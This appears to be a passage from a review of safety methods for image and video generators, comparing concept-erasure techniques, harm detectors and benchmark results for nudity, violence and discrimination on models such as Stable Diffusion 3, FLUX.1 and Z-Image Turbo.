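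The ranking also depends on the detector. Under Q16, KAIST's method was best on shocking images, harassment and hate, but Q16 flagged 55% of its self-harm pictures, compared with 22% of SAFREE's. Under NudeNet, a version of SAFREE with an added safeguard beat KAIST's method on all four sets of nudity prompts. Collapse may explain some of this, since both older detectors can classify a ruined picture as safe. The researchers checked only Qwen3-VL-8B against people's judgments, so they can't show how often the other detectors were wrong.

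The study also gave its own method different settings for each category. When all categories shared one setting, the average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 66.0%, only slightly above TRCE's 64.8%. The method takes 14 seconds per picture, compared with under 3 for the unmodified model. A faster version scored 60.8%, below TRCE.

The new method still did well with very little preparation, averaging 71% when the researchers used only a short label for each part of a harm. But the same group designed the method, wrote its lists of harms and wrote the judge's instructions. If the lists and instructions both reflect one group's idea of what hate looks like, the method could score well while missing forms of hate the group didn't think of. An independent test with new prompts and human judges would be much stronger evidence.

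### Newer image models

The KAIST researchers ran the same I2P prompts on two later models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, without added safeguards. Full violations on the sexual prompts fell from 28% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 10% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 5% with FLUX.1. On the violence prompts, they stayed at 62% with Stable Diffusion 3 and fell only to 52% with FLUX.1. Developers may have filtered sexual images from the training data more strictly than violent ones, which could explain the difference, but the study didn't investigate the cause.

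KAIST's method raised the average safety rate from 41% to 65% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 50% to 81% on FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 test included no competing method, so it shows only that KAIST's method was better than using no method.

The results were different for prompts that describe harm through metaphor. Stable Diffusion 3 produced a full violation on all 100 violent prompts of this kind. UCE made no difference, SAFREE and RECE each prevented one violation, and KAIST's method reduced the total only to 72. On the sexual prompts, RECE cut full violations from 49 to 15. So visible violence isn't always easy to suppress. The older methods rely heavily on the wording of the prompt, and they failed on violence when violent words were absent, though they still helped with sexual content.

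Some recent models need new methods. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies "single-stream" models, which process words and image data with the same weights. Changing those weights to suppress a word also damages the model's ability to draw, so it produces noise. *Z-Erase* solves this by applying the changes only when the model processes words.

With that fix in place, they tested several methods on Z-Image Turbo, using all 4,703 I2P prompts.

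| Method | Nudity detections | "Violence" detections |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Z-Image Turbo | 649 | 1,086 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 362 | 668 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 |
| MACE | 199 | 382 |
| *Z-Erase* | 161 | 324 |

*Z-Erase* worked nearly as well on violence as on nudity, cutting violence detections by 70% and nudity detections by 75%. UCE did much better on nudity than on violence, but it also severely distorted ordinary pictures, and a distorted body is harder for NudeNet to detect. The violence figures also aren't specific to violence, because Jiang and colleagues measured them with Q16, which doesn't distinguish between harms.

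### Video

A video can be harmful even when no single frame is. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a billboard that shows two harmless fragments of text one after the other, which together spell an obscenity. The benchmark has 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, including violence, discrimination and this kind of "temporal risk".

The tests covered four video generators as they stood in 2024, with any safeguards they had. Human raters found pornography in about 1% of the videos that Gen2 made from pornographic prompts and 2% of those from Stable Video Diffusion. For violent prompts, they found violence in 55% and 56%, respectively. Both products had filters that checked finished videos and caught nearly all the sexual content. Gen2 also produced very little gore, at 4%, so its safeguards were not limited to sex.

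Discrimination looked less serious, at 16% to 45%. Miao and colleagues attribute the lower figures mainly to weak models, which could show simple actions but struggled with abstract ideas such as prejudice. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so those figures give little reason to think the problem is minor now.

The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge and compared its scores with people's. The correlation was 0.85 for pornography, 0.83 for both violence and discrimination, 0.68 for illegal activity and 0.60 for disturbing content. The high correlation for discrimination is surprising, given how poorly KAIST's judge agreed with people about harassment. The weak models may have raised it, because an obviously harmless video is easy to judge.

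Research on suppressing concepts in video has partly reused the test concepts of image research. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tests objects, nudity and celebrities, and its objects include the familiar church, parachute and tench. *VideoEraser* (2025) tests a wider range of harms, using 296 prompts from five categories that include violence, terrorism and racism. It describes each category with a list of words to suppress. The list for racism includes "White Supremacy", which has recognisable symbols, but also "Systemic Racism" and "Cultural Appropriation", which are hard to show in a few seconds of video.

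*FOMO* (2026) treats violence as something that depends on the people, weapon, injuries and setting together. Its method replaces "attacks another person with a weapon" with "talks calmly with another healthy person". Describing the whole scene seems better than listing objects, although this description leaves out violence without weapons. For animal abuse, terrorism and racism, the researchers gave the judging model only the category's name as its definition, so the racism score depends on what the model associates with the word "racism".
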